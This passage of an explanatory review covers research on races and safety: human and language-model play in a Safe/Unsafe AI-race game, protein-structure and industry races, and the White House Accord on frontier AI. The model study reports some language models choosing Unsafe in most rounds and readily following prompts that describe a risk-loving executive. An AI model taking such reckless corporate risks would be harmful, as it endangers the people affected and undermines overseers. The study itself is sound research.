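The rules may explain why a higher maximum made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who does the same can expect 59 points. A single Unsafe round would put the player half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even at a maximum of 90 per cent, that round carries only a 10 per cent risk, so the player can expect 99 points. The 2018 essay on incentive gradients criticized theoretical models for letting a tiny shortcut decide the race, as one does here.

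### Did falling behind make people reckless?

The study takes its title from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. The strongest pattern in that analysis was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Suppose two players are level, both chose Safe in the last round, and one of them has a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe next. If the rival had chosen Unsafe instead, that chance would be about 65 per cent. The planned analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, puts the effect at less than half the size and just short of statistical significance. The estimates may differ because some pairs were bolder than others throughout.

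The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe would have about a 57 per cent chance if they were one step further behind. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice of the race. Among players whose own last choice was Unsafe, those ahead are instead estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again.

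The rules also give a losing player a good reason to take risks. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose earns more in every round by choosing Unsafe and risks nothing. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that players take these risks because they fear falling behind, but players who only wanted to earn more would make the same choices. The game differs in this respect from a real race, where a company that is behind can still ruin itself with an accident.

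The experiment also can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. Measuring that would require a comparison with people who develop the same technology alone.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player race to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

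The next table shows how Unsafe play varied with the maximum risk. The human figures exclude the first round. The last row gives the prediction from a simulated population in which players can be always safe, always unsafe or conditional. Conditional players can start with either safe or unsafe play.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
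| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Simulated population | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither people nor any of these models show the sudden switch to safety that the simulation predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring the simulation close to the human results only by adding many random choices and making players much less likely to copy success. This is weak evidence for the theory, because enough randomness would move almost any prediction closer to the middle.

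Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, did switch sharply. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall rate of 33 per cent suggests that it seldom chose Unsafe at the middle level either. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle level and 7 at the highest, compared with 59 if they always choose Safe. Opus 5 therefore seems to have chosen whichever of these two policies was better for the pair. This might be easier against a copy of itself than against a different company's model.

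A model can match the human average and still play very differently. GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate was almost the same as people's, but its rival's last move did little to predict its next choice, whereas that move was the most useful predictor of what people did. People also varied much more than the model. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns and found people in all 11, while almost all of GPT-5-nano's races fitted three.

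### Three, four and five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies.

GPT-5.4-nano's rate is much higher here than in the two-player race, but Pham and colleagues did not run a matching two-player condition. The payoffs also changed with the number of companies. If everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 point a round with two companies, nothing with four and −0.2 with five. A model might therefore avoid Safe because of the lower payoff rather than the number of rivals. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies, small differences may also be due to chance.

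Position had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 87 and 84 per cent. When the instructions described GPT-5-nano's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because choosing Unsafe had helped put companies in the lead. The same problem makes the human results on position hard to interpret.

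These descriptions had a far larger effect than the race itself. In the two-player game, describing the executive as very bold instead of very cautious raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used such models to make strategic decisions could therefore get almost any level of caution it asked for.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. More capable models may do better, but making correct moves in the right format is not enough to show that they understand the game.

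### How far do short games with small stakes carry over?

The prize in the AI race with human participants was worth two pounds, and the session took about 20 minutes. Nobody could bankrupt a company, lose a job or harm a bystander. The choices were also labelled Safe and Unsafe, which may have led some participants to choose what sounded right. The 56 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a real laboratory would cut corners on safety.

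Higher stakes could change behaviour in either direction. A company with billions at risk can hire people to calculate its best choice, which should reduce simple mistakes. But its investors may punish it for falling behind, and its managers may keep the gains from a successful gamble without bearing all the losses. None of these experiments varied the stakes enough to show which influence is stronger.

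In Gneezy and Smorodinsky's auctions, the number of bidders affected total spending only in the first few rounds, before people had gained experience. Companies that release a new model every few months get some practice at competing, but they may get only one attempt at the final stage of a race. The early rounds may therefore be the better guide to how companies would behave at that stage.

The AI race played by people also had only two players, and a setback hurt only the winner. It therefore did not test whether people take more care when an accident would hurt everyone, or less care when they are one of ten contenders who could cause it.

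## Do real races behave as the models say?

Real contenders have far more at stake than people in an experiment, but outsiders can seldom measure how careful they were. An exception is structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Rival teams sometimes race to publish the same structure first. Most journals require them to deposit the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores it on how sharp the data are and how well the model fits them.

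In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether competition makes research worse. In their model, a team that takes longer does better work but runs a greater risk that a rival publishes first. The model predicts that scientists will rush most on important proteins, because those attract more teams. To measure importance, Hill and Stein predicted how often other papers would cite each structure, using only facts that scientists could have known before they began, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein. These citation predictions account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in citations.

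They then compared proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th), in a sample of 16,215 structures from universities and companies. Teams raced each other on about 10 per cent of the important proteins and 6 per cent of the unimportant ones. They finished the important structures two and a half months sooner, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The drop was still about half a standard deviation among projects by the same lead scientist, so it isn't mainly due to careless scientists choosing popular topics.

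### Scientists with less reason to race

Important proteins might be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded consortia that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. The consortia published papers on 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they had less reason to worry about coming second.

The consortia and the competing laboratories did equally good work on unimportant proteins. Their work on important proteins was worse, by about 0.26 standard deviations in the consortia and 0.65 in the competing laboratories. The consortia also took longer over important proteins, while the competing laboratories hurried.

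If important proteins are equally hard for both groups, the difference of about 0.4 standard deviations is the effect of competition. This would be wrong if the consortia picked the easier of the important proteins. Their structures were smaller and simpler on average, but adjusting for size barely changes the result. The true effect could also be larger, because the consortia may have competed a little too.

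Hill and Stein ran two more tests. The first compared human proteins with proteins from other species. Human proteins are more useful for medicine, and teams are 3.3 percentage points more likely to race over them, so if competition matters, we would expect scientists to rush them more. For the second, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some that a rival team was probably working on it and others that probably nobody was.

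| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important and unimportant proteins, competing laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, minus the change in the consortia | 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins | 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: rival likely and unlikely | 6 months shorter | Score for planned checks 3.4 per cent lower |

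One result fits less well. Teams that actually had a rival finished about five months sooner than others, but the quality of their work was almost the same. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, which the archive doesn't record. A team may rush and later find that it was alone. In the survey, respondents said they would hurry a great deal but skip few checks, which supports this explanation for speed but less clearly for quality. They may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip more. Over 8,000 scientists in ten fields gave broadly similar answers, though fewer than one in ten of those contacted completed the survey.

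Rushing also wastes time and money. If careful work takes a year and rushed work six months, a rushed structure that a second team later redoes carefully takes a year and a half in total, because the second team usually has to start with a new experiment. Later work recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, depending on the price of a new structure and on which repeats they count.

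This race is not winner-take-all. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although they got less attention. Scientists cut corners even when second place is worth a good deal. This fits the models in which contenders compete for the difference between the prizes, and it makes the prospect of AI developers sharing a market look less reassuring.

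The results agree with the safety-race models on the direction of the effect, but they don't show how large it would be in AI, because a poor protein structure doesn't endanger the team's rivals and somebody can replace it later. The archive also records whether a team had a rival, but not how its behaviour would change with three rivals or ten.

### Do leaders or followers innovate more?

In the main model of Harris and Vickers, the leader works harder than the follower. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found the opposite among makers of computer disk drives. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more, even after he controlled for technological opportunities, shortages of finance and firm turnover. This agrees with Jennifer Reinganum's work, in which a leader gains less from a new product because it partly replaces the leader's existing sales. If a leader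 already earns 60 and a new drive would earn 100, the leader gains only 40, while a newcomer gains the full 100.

A leader also has a reason to hurry, since it may lose the 60 if a rival gets there first. Igami estimated how strong both motives were for disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to move before their rivals and a substantial cost advantage over newcomers. They still innovated later than the newcomers, and the fear of taking sales from their own products explains at least 51 per cent of the delay. Followers may therefore have innovated sooner because they had less to lose, whether or not being behind spurred them on.

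Lerner found that the pattern was weaker where there were many entrants or where firms made drives for their own computers. He suggests that firms may watch each other less closely in these cases. This is rare field evidence on the effect of the number of contenders, but it covers only who innovates, not the industry's total effort. Firms far behind the leader also survived longer than we would expect if only first place were worth anything.

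Leapfrogging can occur even without rivalry. Suppose two firms each release a better drive once a year, six months apart, and both improve at the same steady rate. The firm that is behind always innovates next, and the lead changes twice a year, although neither firm pays attention to the other. To show that a firm is responding to its rival, one would need to see it change its plans after the rival's release.

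### Drug companies that ignored each other's budgets

Textbooks often illustrate patent races with two drug companies pursuing the same molecule. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested whether companies race like this, using more than 17 years of confidential records from ten large companies. The records showed what each company spent on individual research programmes, such as the search for a particular type of blood-pressure drug. The ten companies carried out about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, according to Cockburn in OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999).

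Cockburn compares a research race to a gold rush. When somebody finds gold, everyone should start digging at once, and each nugget one digger finds should leave less for the others. In drug research, a scientific breakthrough corresponds to the discovery of gold. The researchers identified breakthroughs partly from the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year.

Neither prediction held. A company's spending on a programme depended almost entirely on what it had spent the year before. Once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for scientific opportunities, rivals' spending made no clear difference. Rivals' discoveries seemed to help. When rivals' output of important patents per research dollar was 10 per cent above average, a company's own output was about 2 per cent higher.

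The first finding is weaker evidence against racing than it seems. As Cockburn points out, rivals may give up if one company has a clear head start, and then their budgets won't rise together. The all-pay auction also predicts no correlation, because in equilibrium each contender picks its budget at random, independently of the others. Very steady budgets are evidence against companies choosing at random again every year, but a company might choose once at random and keep to that budget.

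The second finding is harder to reconcile with a winner-take-all race, in which a rival's success should leave less to discover. The researchers tried to allow for breakthroughs that helped everyone at once, but they may have missed some. They conclude that the most extreme forms of rent dissipation probably describe the industry poorly. Their data cover only drug discovery, and they measure success by patents. Companies may race harder in clinical trials, where they are closer to having a product to sell.

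Drug companies and structural biologists may behave more alike than these studies suggest. Cockburn and Henderson measured budgets, whereas Hill and Stein measured speed and care on individual projects. A company can keep its budget steady and still tell its scientists to hurry, so we could learn little from spending figures alone about whether an AI developer was becoming less careful.

### What can outsiders see of the AI race?

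Anyone applying the models to AI must first count the contenders, and even that is difficult. Gan's main example has three laboratories. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The first five develop their own leading models, while Nvidia mainly supplies chips. Five may be too many, because some of these developers may have little chance of coming first, or too few, because the signatories are all American and foreign developers are also in the race.

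The gaps between developers are even harder to measure. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* distinguishes the models companies have released from more advanced ones they keep private. A company that leads in public could have weaker private models than a rival, and a company that seems to have fallen behind may just be between releases. As with disk drives, frequent changes in the public lead could mean fierce rivalry or just different release dates.

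Even if we knew how much of its computing power each laboratory spends on research, we still wouldn't know why it works so fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows that we can infer only the product of decisiveness and the prize's share of the industry's value from a given speed. In Gan's example, raising the prize's share from half to three-quarters while lowering κ, his measure of decisiveness, from 0.075 to 0.05 would produce exactly the same race.

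Laboratories may also work fast because they think the danger is small. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent. If the chance at full speed is that low, his model can explain that speed without a contest for a prize. Gan expects the chance at full speed to be higher than these general estimates. Still, fast development alone is poor evidence that laboratories are trying to beat each other.

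### Contenders who ask for restraint

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* records that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development.

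Contenders would behave this way if they feared a shared disaster and each hesitated to slow down alone, but they would also want a truce in an ordinary spending race. In the Tullock contest, which includes no danger, equal laboratories all gain if they agree to spend less. Critics of government intervention warn that it could mainly protect existing firms and their profits.

We would learn more from the details of what a company supports. A limit on research spending would save every company money even if it did nothing for safety. Support for costly inspections of private models would be harder to explain as a way to save money, though inspections could still burden small newcomers more than large companies.

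In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that is behind always races, so a racing follower doesn't necessarily show that restraint has failed. The leader chooses how far to go beyond the level that safety research has reached, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A leader that never paused would be better evidence of failure, but nobody can measure the safe level precisely enough to say when a leader should pause.

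A company might pause after a serious accident because it fears a catastrophe, but it might also fear lawsuits or want to fix a faulty product.

### Will the White House Accord slow the race?

The accord has four layers of safeguards. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, with attention to cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. A separate internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks independently, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, includes no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

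In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before. Better safety work could still reduce the danger, but in his model laboratories respond by speeding up:

| Change in Gan's example | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Safety's share of computing power rises from 5% to 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
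| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| Common limit on research that delays the end of the takeoff period by 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |

If laboratories kept their original speed, the more productive safety research would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 63 per cent. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this response, because each laboratory would still choose its own speed.

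The model doesn't let laboratories react to what they learn about each other, so audits in it can affect only safety. Gan's prediction follows almost directly from this omission. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that audits could let rivals learn about each other's private models sooner. If so, audits might slow the race without any speed limit. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. The regular meetings might also help rivals learn about each other, though Gan notes that they may raise antitrust concerns.

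It is too soon to tell whether the accord has changed anyone's speed. A slowdown would not refute Gan's explanation, because laboratories in his model also slow down if they discover that delay removes more of the danger than they thought. An unchanged speed would not confirm it either, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model may keep racing even when they could sustain a slower pace. A better test would be whether laboratories changed their plans once auditors began telling each of them what the others had built.
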